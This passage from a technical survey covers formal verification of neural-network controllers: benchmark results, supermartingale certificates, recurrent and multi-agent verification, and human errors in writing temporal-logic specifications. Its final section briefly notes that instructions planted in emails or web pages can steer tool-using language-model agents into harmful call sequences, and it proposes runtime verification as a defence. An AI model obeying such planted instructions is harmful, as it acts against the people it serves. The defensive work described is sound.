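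Giacobbe and colleagues compared their method with leading hardware model checkers on 634 tasks from 11 textbook-style designs, with a limit of five hours per task. The table gives the number of tasks that each tool completed:

| Tool | Safety (206 tasks) | Liveness (219) | Both combined (209) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New neural method | 190 | 192 | 172 |
| nuXmv | 206 | 180 | 154 |
| rIC3 | 196 | 110 | 129 |
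| ABC | 206 | 78 | 96 |
| 2024 neural method | – | 172 | – |

The neural method completed 554 tasks and nuXmv completed 540, so the main difference is speed. On the combined tasks, the neural method was faster than the best of the other tools in 61 per cent of cases, and at least a hundred times faster in 43 per cent. On tasks that tested only safety, conventional tools were often faster and solved more. For one design, the neural method completed 4 of 20 safety tasks, while all three conventional tools completed all 20.

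Linear certificates alone solved 48 per cent of all tasks, and adding neurons raised this to 87 per cent. The method relies on a finite number of states, so it doesn't apply directly to a neural controller with real-valued states. The conditions still apply if the rank has a lower bound and falls by at least a fixed amount each time.

### Certificates for random systems

Random faults or disturbances can make an invariant useless. Suppose a fault randomly reverses the good controller's output in one step out of ten. The next state is then 0.8x with 90 per cent probability and 1.6x with 10 per cent probability. Several faults could occur in a row, so no bounded interval around zero is invariant, but a long series of faults is unlikely.

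A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never above its current value. In this example, the expected next value of x² is 0.9 × 0.64x² + 0.1 × 2.56x² = 0.832x², so x² is a supermartingale. If a supermartingale is never negative, the probability that it ever reaches 1 is at most its starting value. When the state starts at x = 0.5, x² starts at 0.25, so the probability that the state ever leaves the range between −1 and 1 is at most 25 per cent. The same calculation shows that the state converges to zero with probability 1.

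The bound depends on the certificate. Using |x|³ instead of x² lowers it to 12.5 per cent, but x⁴ is not a supermartingale because its expected value grows by 2.4 per cent per step. The true probability of a violation is at least 1 per cent, since faults in the first two steps are enough to cause one.

In *Complete ω-Regular Supermartingale Certificates*, Abate and Ichtchenko (2026) address a wider class of requirements that includes all of LTL. They write each requirement as a list of conditions of the form "A happens only finitely often, or B happens infinitely often". They then split the proof into simpler tasks, which are showing that the system reaches certain regions with probability 1 and showing that it stays there.

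One of their examples is a casino that lends money. A gambler starts with one dollar and wins or loses a dollar at each toss of a fair coin. While the gambler is in debt, the coin is slightly biased against them. The question is whether the gambler eventually stays in debt forever. With the fair coin, they fall into debt with probability 1, but the expected time to do so is infinite. A certificate that has to fall by a fixed amount per step on average can't prove that they fall into debt, because it would imply a finite expected time. Once in debt, the gambler might never recover. If the chance of winning is 45 per cent, for example, someone one dollar in debt gets back to zero with a probability of only about 82 per cent. Each time the gambler falls into debt, there is therefore at least an 18 per cent chance that they never get out, so with probability 1 they eventually stay in debt forever.

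Earlier certificates for this class were sound, but a system could satisfy a requirement without having one. Abate and Ichtchenko give the first certificates that assign a single number to each state and always exist if the requirement holds with probability 1. Their result covers systems whose states can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, as in the casino. It doesn't extend to the continuous states of most physical plants, although their way of splitting up the proof does.

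A program may also fail to find a certificate that exists. Tools usually search among functions of a fixed form, such as polynomials of a given degree, and the requirement that the certificate never be negative rules out many candidates. *Weakly Non-Negative Supermartingales for Omega-Regular Verification* (2026) relaxes this requirement and reports that the search then succeeds substantially more often.

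## What changes when the network has memory or the environment can choose?

Most of the networks discussed so far compute each output from the current input alone, and the plant then has one possible next state. Verification is harder when the network has memory, because it can give different outputs for the same input, and when the environment can choose, because one starting state can lead to many runs.

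### A network that remembers

A recurrent network keeps a list of numbers as its memory and updates it with every input. For example, a network might have a single memory value h, which starts at zero. At each step, it replaces h with ReLU(0.5h + x), where x is the input, and outputs the new h. If the input is always 1, the outputs are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2.

Suppose every input between 0 and 1 must give an output of at most 1. This network meets the requirement at the first step and violates it at the second. An input-output property is therefore not enough to specify the behaviour of a recurrent network, even one that controls nothing.

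An engineer can treat the memory as a second input and give it a range too. If h lies between 0 and 2 and x between 0 and 1, the new h also lies between 0 and 2, so the range is an inductive invariant and the output never exceeds 2. For a real network, someone has to find such a range, and if it is too wide, the verifier may report violations that no sequence of inputs can produce.

Zhang, Shinn and colleagues, in *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Cognitive Tasks via Reachability Analysis*, verify networks that neuroscientists use as models of decision-making. In the experiment being modelled, a person watches dots drift left or right amid random motion and reports the direction. The network receives noisy evidence over many steps and must settle near 1 or −1. One property requires the correct choice if every piece of evidence exceeds a threshold. They also check whether one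 large sample can trigger a choice against all the remaining evidence. Both checks concern a whole sequence of inputs, although the network does not control a plant.

### Unrolling the memory

For a fixed number of steps, a feedforward network can compute exactly what a recurrent one does. Akintunde, Kevorchian and colleagues (2019), in *Verification of RNN-Based Neural Agent-Environment Systems*, build this feedforward network with one layer per step. Each layer combines the memory from the previous layer with the next input, so the earlier layers have to carry later inputs forward until they are used. In the "input on start" version, the first layer multiplies all inputs by their weights and the network carries the results forward. The "input on demand" version carries the original inputs and multiplies each one only when it is needed.

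In a closed loop, the controller acts at every step. Their tool, RNSVerify, adds a new unrolling for each action, which starts again from the first input. For k steps there are k unrollings, each with up to k layers that carry up to k inputs, so the query grows with the cube of k. The researchers measured this on a controller with 16 memory values that balances a pendulum:

| Steps | Variables, input on start | Variables, input on demand |
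|---|---|---|
| 1 | 273 | 273 |
| 2 | 736 | 620 |
| 4 | 2,494 | 1,590 |
| 8 | 11,130 | 4,970 |

At eight steps, the solver took between 240 and 693 seconds with input on start and about 0.7 seconds with input on demand.

One test required the pendulum to be no more than π/70, about 2.6 degrees, to the left of vertical after three steps. RNSVerify found a violation in which the pendulum starts upright and at rest, and the controller pushes left three times and never counters the fall. The tool used a ReLU network in place of the pendulum's equations, so the violation would need to be replayed on the original equations.

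A query can avoid the cubic growth by keeping the memory as a set of variables and linking each step to the one before. Its size then grows in proportion to the number of steps, but errors can still build up in the memory. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* gives an example with two inputs between 0 and 1 and a memory z:

new z = ReLU(ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + z)

The second term is never smaller than the first, so z stays at zero forever. A tool that bounds each term separately finds that z is at most 1 after one step, 2 after two and 3 after three.

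The decision-making networks run for 110 steps. Zhang and colleagues note that, at that depth, exact methods must handle too many neurons and approximate ones accumulate too much error. The task has only a few phases, each lasting many steps, so their tool can use one invariant to cover a whole phase instead of following every step.

### When the environment can choose

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues (2021), in *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, study networks without memory in environments where an action may lead to any of several next states. One example is a frozen lake of three rows of three tiles. The agent starts in one corner, the goal is the opposite corner, and the other two corners are holes. The agent chooses a direction, but the ice is slippery, so it may instead move at a right angle to either side. With three possible moves per step,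 ten steps give up to 59,049 runs. The runs all start on the same tile and split where their moves differ, so together they form a tree.

The paper illustrates this with a controller that goes down from tile 1, left from 2, up from 4, right from 5 and 8, and down from 6. If an agent that hits the edge stays where it is, one can check three CTL formulas by hand:

- **AG (not in a hole)** is true, since no slip from any of these tiles leads to a hole.
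- **AF (at the goal)** is false, because the agent can slip against the edge at tile 1 every time.
- **AG EF (at the goal)** is true, because from every tile the agent can reach, some series of moves leads to the goal.

LTL can express the first two requirements, but not the third. It can still help with the simpler question of whether any run reaches the goal. An engineer can check the LTL formula "the agent is never at the goal", and any counterexample is a run that reaches it. CTL becomes necessary when the goal must remain reachable at every step.

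The controller is fixed, so only the effect of the ice can vary. "E" therefore means that the ice could carry the agent to the goal, not that the agent can steer there.

### A loop that can run any program

Without a time limit, no algorithm can decide "AF (at the goal)" for every neural network in a closed loop, even if each state has only one next state. Akintunde and colleagues prove this by making the loop simulate a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on an unlimited tape. A verifier that could decide every "eventually" requirement could also decide whether any given Turing machine ever stops, which no algorithm can do.

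The construction stores the tape in the digits of two numbers. Suppose the symbols are 0, 1 and 2, the tape to the left of the current cell is 0.12 and the tape to the right is 0.21, with the nearest cell first. The machine writes a 1 and moves right:

1. The 1 goes to the front of the left number, which becomes (1 + 0.12)/10 = 0.112.
2. The first digit of the right number, 2, becomes the current symbol.
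3. The right number becomes 10 × 0.21 − 2 = 0.1.

A ReLU network can do all of this if it can read a first digit, which means rounding 2.1 down to 2. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* argues that this part of the proof is wrong, because rounding down is discontinuous and ReLU networks compute only continuous functions. The paper instead derives undecidability from an existing result on recurrent networks.

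The original construction can be repaired, however. The number's digits are only 0, 1 and 2, so ten times the number always lies between 0 and 0.23, between 1 and 1.23, or between 2 and 2.23. A continuous function can rise in the gaps between these ranges. For instance, if x is ten times the number, ReLU(2x − 0.5) − ReLU(2x − 1.5) is 0 on the first range and 1 on the other two.

The undecidability proof needs numbers with unlimited digits. A controller and plant simulated with 32-bit numbers have a finite number of states, so the question is decidable in principle, though there are usually far too many states to check. Even where the question is undecidable in general, a tool may still answer it for particular systems.

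### What a time limit changes

The verification problem becomes decidable if every temporal operator has a step limit. Akintunde and colleagues prove this for a bounded version of CTL, assuming piecewise linear environments with a limited number of next states. How hard the problem is depends on the formula.

Checking that every run is safe for k steps is coNP-complete. A problem is in coNP if every "no" answer has short evidence that a computer can check quickly, and here that evidence is one unsafe run. Checking an input-output property of a ReLU network belongs to the same class, so by this measure neither the steps nor the environment's choices make the problem harder.

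Formulas that mix A and E are harder. The researchers show that verifying bounded CTL as a whole is PSpace-hard, which means at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory and unlimited time. Their proof starts from a standard PSpace-hard problem, which is to decide statements such as "for every x there is a y such that for every z, some condition holds", where each variable is true or false. Each step of the loop sets one variable to a value the environment chooses. The formula has an A for each "for every" and an E for each "there is", and the network checks the condition at the end.

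They also show that the problem is in coNExpTime, which means that whenever the answer is no, there is evidence that a computer can check in exponential time, though the evidence itself may be exponentially long. For example, refuting the claim that some run reaches the goal requires showing that every run misses it, and with three choices per step, 20 steps give about 3.5 billion runs. The problem's exact difficulty lies somewhere between the two results.

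### The frozen lake and VerticalCAS

The 2021 paper's tool, VENMAS, can put the whole tree into one query or write a separate query for each run. The better option depends on the system:

| Requirement | One query | A query per run |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen lake: avoid the holes for 8 steps | 3,476 s | 10 s |
| Frozen lake: avoid the holes for 10 steps | more than an hour | 111 s |
| Frozen lake: avoid the holes and be at the goal at step 10 | 31 s | 0.4 s |
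| VerticalCAS, initial descent 19.5 feet per second: safe at step 10 | 0.5 s | 170 s |
| VerticalCAS, initial descent 39.5 feet per second: safe at step 10 | 1,302 s | 1,855 s |

On the lake, the position in each separate run is known exactly at every step, so the tool can discard safe runs without calling the solver. A single query for the whole tree must use ranges covering all three possible next tiles, and these soon become too loose. In VerticalCAS, the ranges stay tight even after ten steps, and separate queries only add work.

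The trained frozen-lake controller avoided the holes in every run that the tool could check, but it could not guarantee reaching the goal at a given step. The second result is not evidence of poor training, because an agent in the starting corner may hit the edge whichever direction it chooses. If hitting the edge leaves the agent in place, no controller could make that guarantee.

The competition results described earlier covered only a pilot who follows one fixed rule. In the VerticalCAS result, VENMAS lets the pilot choose again every second among the three accelerations for each advisory. With an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft stay more than 100 feet apart in altitude for ten seconds under every combination of these choices. At 22.5 feet per second, the tool found a run in which the pilot always chooses the gentlest climb and the vertical distance shrinks to 97.7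 feet after three seconds. The proof does not cover accelerations between the three values.

### Several agents with memory

*LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, by Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, covers systems in which several networks with memory act at once and the environment may have many possible next states. Each network observes only part of the environment. The system's full state consists of the environment's state and every network's memory.

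Because LTL without a time limit is undecidable, the tool combines three partial methods and returns "unknown" if none of them gives an answer:

| Requirement | Methods that can prove it | Methods that can refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Always φ | invariant | unrolling |
| Eventually φ | unrolling | repeated state, invariant |
| ψ until φ | unrolling | unrolling, repeated state, invariant |

To find an invariant, the tool either starts from the initial states and adds their successors until nothing new appears, or starts from all states and follows them forward until only safe ones remain. An invariant can also refute "eventually φ" by proving that φ is always false.

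The tool can also refute "eventually φ" by searching for a repeated state, as described earlier. Here the network's memory must also return to its earlier value, because otherwise the network may act differently the second time.

The published algorithm for this search is flawed because it checks only whether the sets of possible states at two different steps overlap. In an earlier example, x started between 2 and 3 and fell by 0.4 per step until it reached the goal. The sets at steps 0 and 1 overlap, but no run repeats a state. A sound search must require a single run to return to a state it has already visited.

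For nested formulas, the method needs a way to solve the inner formula first. All nested formulas in the experiments had time limits of at most nine steps, so the experiments did not test nested formulas without a limit, such as "always eventually".

To check each step, the tool first computes fast bounds, carrying them forward through both the state and the memory. If the bounds are too loose, it uses them to fix as many ReLUs as possible as active or inactive, then runs an exact query. All the functions involved must be piecewise linear. The paper calls this assumption "insignificant" because such functions can approximate others arbitrarily closely, but as with trained plants, the proof then covers only the approximation.

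### How well does it work?

One test required a cart to keep a pole balanced forever. For a controller with two layers of 16 memory values, the tool proved all four angle limits, in 5 to 12 seconds each. For a controller with one layer of 32, it proved the strictest limit, 4.5 degrees, in 41 seconds but timed out on two looser ones. The 4.5-degree proof also covers those two, since a pole that stays within 4.5 degrees also stays within 6. The formula as printed limits the angle on only one side, so a pole that fell the other way would not violate it.

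In another test, a pendulum had to swing up eventually. Verification runs took 32 to 183 seconds with 10 memory values and 36 minutes to almost two hours with 20. With two layers of 10, three of the four runs exceeded the 10,000-second limit. The pendulum's starting position is uncertain, so any "false" verdict is reliable only if the software avoids the flaw in the printed algorithm.

The researchers compared speed on a simulated moon lander in the wind, whose controller has two layers of 32. The lander's tilt had to be below 6 degrees after a given number of steps:

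| Steps | RNSVerify | 2023 method | New method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 5.8 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 8 | timeout | 336 s | 193 s |
| 10 | timeout | 1,392 s | 396 s |

The 2023 method, by Hosseini and Lomuscio, uses the exact queries but not the bounds. In the paper, the new method is described as about an order of magnitude faster than this one at larger numbers of steps, but at ten steps it was only 3.5 to 4 times faster across the three tilt limits tested. The largest gains came in the first few steps, where bounds alone were often enough. The new method was 150 to 170 times faster than RNSVerify at five steps.

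In the last experiment, two or four agents had to cover landmarks without colliding. Run time grew almost exponentially with the number of steps. According to the paper, "eventually always at a landmark" held within the limits and "always eventually at a landmark" did not. This is impossible, because with these limits the first formula implies the second. The two formulas are probably swapped, which would mean that the agent kept returning to landmarks but did not stay.

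### Newer methods for recurrent controllers

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) computes exact reachable sets when both the controller and the plant are recurrent ReLU networks. It uses hybrid zonotopes, which combine the usual factors that range between −1 and 1 with factors that can only be −1 or 1. When a ReLU's input could be positive or negative, a two-valued factor indicates whether the ReLU is active, so one hybrid zonotope can represent many separate pieces exactly.

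The method stores each starting state together with the state it leads to, so the same set can be used to find where the system can go and which starting states lead to a given region, such as an unsafe one. The method avoids building an unrolled network, but each step can still add binary factors. If users limit the number of these factors, the method over-approximates some ReLUs by triangles, which it ranks by area.

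*Improved Sum-of-Squares Stability Verification of Neural-Network-Based Controllers* (Detailleur, Ducard and Onder, 2025) extends a method based on Lyapunov functions to recurrent networks, to verify stability with no time limit. The method also works with nonlinear plants and helps determine which starting states the system settles from.

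## What must be specified besides the formula, and do people get the formula right?

The VerticalCAS results hold only for the few accelerations that the benchmark lets the pilot choose, but the formula does not include this limit. Every claim about a closed loop depends on similar assumptions about the starting states, the plant's equations, disturbances, the sensors, the controller's timing and the meaning of each basic statement in the formula.

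### How assumptions change the verdict

The formula "G (gap ≥ 5)" requires a car to stay at least 5 metres behind the car ahead. Suppose a network brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared whenever the measured gap is below 20 metres, and otherwise holds the car's speed. Whether the car stays far enough back depends on how fast it is closing in at the last moment when the network decides not to brake. The table gives the highest closing speed at which the requirement still holds. Each row keeps the assumptions above it and changes one:

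| Assumption | Highest safe closing speed, metres per second |
|---|---|
| Steady lead car, exact sensor, immediate reaction | 8.6 |
| The network acts only once per second | 6.5 |
| The sensor may read up to 2 metres too high | 5.9 |
| The lead car may brake at up to 0.5 metres per second squared | 5.0 |
| A wet road halves the controlled car's braking | 3.2 |

In the first row, the car has 15 metres to lose its closing speed v, and braking takes v²/5 metres. In the second, the gap may drop below 20 metres just after the network has acted, so it can shrink by up to another v metres before braking starts. At a closing speed of 6 metres per second, the requirement holds in the first two rows and can fail in the other three, although the network and the formula are the same in all five.

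The specification must also define "gap". A plant's equations often track one point per car. If that point is the centre and both cars are 4.5 metres long, a gap of 5 metres between the points leaves half a metre between the bumpers.

Terms are harder to define when a requirement comes from a law. Sogokon and colleagues describe a German traffic rule that forbids overtaking drivers from endangering those behind them. Researchers who formalised the rule first had to decide what "endanger" means. Another team checked an unmanned aircraft against the British Rules of the Air, but formalised only three passages of the roughly 15,000-word text. The value of such a proof depends on how well the formula matches the intended meaning and how well the model matches the real aircraft.

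The company Mobileye replaced the legal duty of "reasonable care" with explicit rules, including a formula for the minimum distance between vehicles. Critics objected that these rules only keep a vehicle from causing accidents, which is a weaker aim than avoiding them. A vehicle can satisfy the rules and still be in a crash that someone else causes.

One way to handle an unpredictable environment is to state the assumptions about it in a contract. For example, a contract can require a car to keep its distance from the lead car as long as the lead car brakes at no more than 0.5 metres per second squared. If the lead car brakes harder, the proof no longer applies, and the car may or may not be safe.

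### Control timing and the taxiing aircraft

Timing affects what a tool can prove as well as what is true. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (ArjomandBigdeli, Mata and Bak, 2024) concerns an aircraft that taxis at 5 metres per second, steers by camera and must never leave the runway. Its state is its distance p from the centre line and its heading error θ. The distance changes at rate 5 sin θ and the heading at rate tan φ, where φ is the steering angle. A network estimates p and θ from each image, and the controller sets φ to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

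The researchers divide the possible states into 128 × 128 cells. For each cell, they bound the steering angle and compute which cells the aircraft could occupy one time step later. A backward search from the states off the runway then finds every cell that might lead there. From the remaining cells, the aircraft stays on the runway forever. The result depends strongly on how often the controller acts:

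| Control actions per second | Share of cells from which the tool proves safety |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 2 | 89% |
| 10 | 76% |
| 100 | 0% |
| Continuous control | 84% |

More frequent control usually makes a vehicle steer better, so the fall to zero comes from the analysis rather than from how the aircraft behaves. The other cells are undetermined, and the tool has not shown any of them to be unsafe.

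A rough calculation suggests why the method breaks down. If the cells span a 20-metre runway, each is about 16 centimetres wide. With a heading error of 10 degrees, the aircraft moves sideways by less than a centimetre in a hundredth of a second. It can reach the next cell only from the edge of its own, but the tool must still record the move as possible. The next step can start from anywhere in the new cell, including its far edge. In the tool's model, the aircraft can therefore cross a cell every hundredth of a second, which is a sideways speed of 16 metres per second.

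For continuous control, ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues replace the network in each cell with a linear function plus a band of possible error. The function's output changes continuously with the state, so the analysis can take longer steps without assuming the steering stays fixed during each one.

The 84 per cent result depends on the network staying within the error bands, which has not been fully proved. When the researchers checked this with α,β-CROWN and another verifier, nnenum, the tools left about 80 per cent of the cells undecided, even with up to 12 hours per query. The tools confirmed that the network stayed within its band in most of the remaining cells, but in a few it exceeded the band by around 5 per cent. Widening all the bands by 10 per cent lowered the verified share only to 83 per cent, but most of the checks still failed to finish.

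ArjomandBigdeli and colleagues suspect that the queries were hard because each compares the output with a function of the input, and the tools did not accept such comparisons directly. VNN-LIB 2.0 can now express them, but this does not make the queries easier to solve.

### Requirements for a camera

Nobody can define a stop sign in pixels, so Xie and colleagues put a second network, the sign detector from the earlier example, into the specification. They suggest training the detector on different data from the network being verified, and preferably with a different architecture, so that the two are less likely to make the same mistakes. Regulators might also supply detectors as official references.

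Xie and colleagues' prototype checked small networks that recognise handwritten digits or ten kinds of traffic sign, in images of at most 28 × 28 pixels. One property required the main network to recognise whatever the second network recognised. It held for all the traffic-sign networks, but for the digit networks it failed in every check except one, which timed out. The traffic-sign result is surprising because the property covers every possible image, including noise. They attribute it to the low resolution, but the property would also hold vacuously if the second network never detected its sign.

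The guarantee rests on the detector. If snow on a sign fools both networks, the car can drive on without violating the specification.

A second network, an autoencoder, can also exclude irrelevant images. It learns to reproduce its training images and usually does badly on unfamiliar ones, so a specification can be limited to images that the autoencoder reproduces well. Counterexamples for digit networks often looked like random noise without this restriction, but the ones that Xie and colleagues show with it look much more like digits.

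The taxiing study uses a network to generate a runway image from the aircraft's state and two further inputs, each between −0.8 and 0.8, that represent variations in the surroundings. The generator and the controller are joined into one network that takes the state as input, so the requirement can be written in metres and degrees. Earlier researchers had reduced the images from 200 × 360 pixels in colour to 8 × 16 in greyscale to make verification feasible. The guarantee covers only images that the generator can produce, which may not include fog or another aircraft on the runway.

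A third approach leaves out the images and assumes a limit on the network's error. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) applies this approach to what appears to be the same taxiing controller, since the settings match after converting degrees to radians. The aircraft starts on the centre line, and the errors can take their worst permitted values at every moment for 20 seconds.

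The researchers took the limits from the network's errors on simulated test images. The aircraft stays on the runway when the limits are wide enough to include 99.68 per cent of these errors, but it can leave the runway when they include 99.7 per cent, a difference of two images in 10,000. With other settings, the same controller remains safe at 99.7 per cent.

Even if 99.68 per cent of images stay within the error limits, there is about a 47 per cent chance that at least one of the 200 images in a run exceeds them, assuming the camera takes ten images per second and errors are independent. One large error need not take the aircraft off the runway, but the proof no longer covers that run. Errors are probably not independent, though, because neighbouring images look alike. Large errors are therefore likely to come in groups, which could be worse for steering.

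The limits can also change over time. In a second example, a lunar rover driving in the dark loses track of its position by up to 0.1 metres per second in each direction until it switches on its headlights. Lin, Pinto and Bansal compute how long it can safely drive without them. For one controller, they also simulated 10,000 random runs from each state, but these runs missed many unsafe states because random errors rarely keep pushing the rover the wrong way.

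*From Decoupled to Coupled* (Luo and Liu, 2026) proves an error limit, instead of assuming one, for a network that locates several key points in an image, for instance on a parked aircraft. The method computes a set that contains all the network's possible outputs for a range of images, then searches it for an output whose errors are too large. It considers the errors of all the points together because an equal shift of every point changes the aircraft's estimated position but not its angle, while opposite shifts can change the angle. The range of images consists of one original and all mixtures of it with slightly altered copies, so a photograph from another viewpoint would need its own proof.

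Engineers can use temporal logics for perception streams to state requirements on the objects a detector reports in each video frame. A formula in Timed Quality Temporal Logic, for example, might require that any object reported as a cyclist with high confidence is still classified as a cyclist in the next five frames. Engineers can check this on recorded video without defining a cyclist in pixels. The formula tests the detector's consistency, so a detector that never reports a cyclist passes. Finding that error requires labelled video or a second sensor.

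### From a network property to a system property

A verified property of the network is still not the requirement on the car. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge*, by Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues, divides the argument between them into three lemmas. Suppose the network in the car example receives the measured gap divided by 100, and the software multiplies its output by 5 to get an acceleration. The lemmas are then:

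1. The network's output is at most −0.5 whenever its input is below 0.2, and it is never above 0.
2. With any network that has this property, the controller brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared or more whenever the measured gap is below 20 metres, and it never speeds up.
3. With any controller that does this, the gap never falls below 5 metres, given the assumptions and the closing speed in one row of the table.

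Only the first lemma concerns a particular network, and an ordinary verifier can check it. The other two hold for every network with the same property, so after retraining, an engineer needs to repeat only the first check. The third lemma contains the plant, the sensor and the timing. Teuber and colleagues' aircraft proofs have a similar structure, with the control envelope as the middle condition. Cordeiro and colleagues state their chain for ordinary programs and note that physical systems also need continuous variables and differential equations.

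The second lemma can fail to carry over cleanly, though it looks trivial here, because networks represent everything as numbers. Suppose the network also receives 1 if the road is wet and 0 if it is dry. A verifier that allows the whole range from 0 to 1 may report a violation at 0.4, a value that represents neither condition. Checking the two values separately avoids this, but ten such inputs give 1,024 combinations to check.

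Cordeiro and colleagues call this mismatch the embedding gap. They know of only one language, Vehicle, that tries to bridge it. Its users define the conversion between ordinary values and network inputs as part of the specification. The compiler then produces queries for a verifier and passes the result to the proof assistant Agda, where the user can prove the rest.

### Do people write what they mean?

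None of these lemmas helps if the formula at the end is wrong. *Little Tricky Logic* (Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues, 2022) began after a roboticist made a mistake while explaining LTL in a talk and an audience that partly knew the logic did not notice. The researchers asked students in a logic course, and researchers who had used LTL before, to translate short statements in both directions. Most of the statements concerned a panel with three coloured lights. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

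| Participants | English to LTL | LTL to English |
|---|---|---|
| 57 students | 47% | 23% |
| 29 researchers | 28% | 15% |
| 11 students, thinking aloud | 47% | 24% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them, and the most common mistake was to leave out "always". Leaving it out of the earlier recovery requirement gives "gap < 20 → F[0,10] gap ≥ 20", which applies only at the first moment of a run. A car that starts with a gap of 30 metres satisfies this formula whatever happens afterwards. A verifier would prove it quickly, and the result would not reveal the mistake.

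Half of the 57 students, and nine of the 11, also wrongly took "φ until ψ" to be true even if ψ never happens. Some participants thought "eventually always red" means that the light must stay on from the first time it is red, but the formula allows it to flicker first.

These error rates probably overstate how often people make mistakes in everyday work. Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had produced many mistakes in an earlier round, and asked the students to check only the syntax of their formulas. Some of the English was also ambiguous. "Blue will turn on" could mean that the blue light is on at some point, or that it changes from off to on. The researchers classed 18 of the first group's 285 formulas as correct for an unintended reading.

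Translating a formula is easier than judging whether it guarantees the desired outcome. *STL: Surprisingly Tricky Logic* (Siu, Leahy and Mann, 2023) tested this judgement in 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 situations from a game of capture the flag on a grid, with an STL specification for the blue team. They had to decide whether the blue team would win with every plan that met the specification, could lose with some such plan, or had no plan that could meet it.

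Participants were right 45 per cent of the time on average. Half of the specifications were valid, so always answering "valid" would have scored about 50 per cent. Participants leaned towards that answer. They were usually right about valid specifications but usually wrong about those that allowed blue to lose, which a safety review has to catch.

Presenting the formulas in English or as decision trees did not significantly improve scores, although participants preferred the English. Familiarity with formal methods helped a little, but participants who had it were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that described formal specifications as interpretable or made similar claims. None of the papers had tested this on anyone besides their own authors.

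The game differs from engineering practice, where reviewers know their system and have more at stake. Real specifications are also often longer than the ones in the experiment, which had 17 to 49 symbols.

### Formulas from language models and from data

Language models can translate requirements into formulas, but the result can be wrong even when they handle the notation well. *ReasonSTL* (2026) trains a model to translate in steps and rewards correct intermediate steps as well as the final formula. The model can call small tools, for example to convert "30 minutes" into a number. An automatic checker tests whether the model chose a suitable tool and used it correctly, and whether each condition has the right signal, threshold and direction of inequality. A second program scores the structure of the finished formula.

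The system also has a rule for the ambiguity that affected the students. It treats phrases such as "rises above" as a change only if the requirement explicitly describes a move from violating a condition to meeting it, or the reverse. This makes translations consistent, but they may not match what the writer meant. If an alarm must sound when the temperature "rises above 80", only the writer knows whether it must also sound when the temperature starts at 85, so a better translator would have to ask.

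When an older system already does the same job, its records can supply requirements for the network. *Specification Generation for Neural Networks in Systems* (Chaudhary, Lin and colleagues, 2024) does this for networks that control internet congestion or choose the quality of streamed video. A program called SpecTRA reads the recorded decisions of two conventional algorithms for each task. It looks for ranges of measurements in which the two algorithms together used only some of the possible outputs, and merges similar ranges. The resulting specification requires the network to choose one of the outputs they used in each range.

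For the video controller, this produced 30 rules. One applies when the buffer holds 4 to 5 seconds of video and each of the last three pieces took at least 2.8 seconds to download. The controller must then choose the lowest or second-lowest of its six quality levels, which makes sense because playback might otherwise stop.

On test data, the rules for the two tasks applied to between 59 and 96 per cent of the conventional algorithms' decisions, while the hand-written specifications from the 2023 verification competition applied to none. However, the algorithms sometimes broke the rules derived from their own behaviour, and one congestion algorithm did so in 21 per cent of the test cases the rules covered.

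Chaudhary and colleagues therefore present the rules as guidance. Breaking a rule may be a mistake or an improvement, and following the rules may reproduce the old algorithms' faults. Each rule is also an input-output property. Its inputs include the last few measurements, but it restricts only one output, so it cannot set a deadline for recovery.

### Testing a formula on example traces

The best reply to these findings is that engineers can test a formula instead of relying on their reading of it. They can collect traces, decide from the behaviour alone which are acceptable, and have a computer evaluate the formula on each. One trace is enough to expose the missing "always" in the recovery requirement. If the gap starts at 30 metres, falls to 6 and stays there, the formula is true although the car never recovers.

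Software can also produce the traces. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) translates dangerous traffic situations into STL and describes a tool, STL Debugger, that generates a signal satisfying a given formula. If the signal looks wrong, the user revises the formula and tries again. The researchers used the tool to correct their own drafts and found it useful even for people with a background in logic. Siu and colleagues also recommend showing example runs beside a specification, though they did not test whether this helps.

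Letting a computer check whether a trace satisfies a formula is safer than checking by hand. Siu and colleagues reanalysed the answers from *Little Tricky Logic* and found that participants had more trouble recognising traces that violate a formula than traces that satisfy it.

Examples can't prove that a formula is right, and they are useful only if they include cases where the candidate formulas give different verdicts. Deadlines of ten and eleven seconds give the same verdict on every trace except those in which the car takes between ten and eleven seconds to recover. An engineer who is unsure between two formulas can use a generator to produce a signal that satisfies one and violates the other, then decide whether that behaviour is acceptable.

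Recorded traces from a real vehicle can also test the other assumptions. If the car in the first example ever brakes at less than 2.5 metres per second squared when the network outputs a full-braking command, the plant's equations are wrong, even if the formula is true of that run. Simulated traces can't reveal this error, because the simulator uses the same equations.

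## Can the same logics specify language-model agents?

A language-model agent acts by calling tools, which are programs that, for example, look up an order or send an email. The model writes a tool's name and arguments, other software runs the tool, and the result becomes part of the model's next input. This is a closed loop, but no equations describe the agent's surroundings, which include customers, databases and web pages.

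*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that an instruction planted in an email or a web page can lead an agent to cause damage through a series of tool calls that each look ordinary. Checking each call separately can therefore miss the damage.

### A refund rule on two traces

An agent's trace is a finite list of calls, each with its arguments and its result. The basic statements of a formula are tests on a call, such as "this call issues a refund" or "this call looked up a customer and found one". Suppose a shop allows no refund before the agent has confirmed the customer's identity. In finite-trace LTL, the rule is:

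(not refund) W (identity confirmed)

The operator W, "weak until", is "until" with the alternative that the first condition holds throughout. Here are two traces:

| Step | Compliant trace | Violating trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | find_customer(email) → customer 17 | get_order(5) → paid by card |
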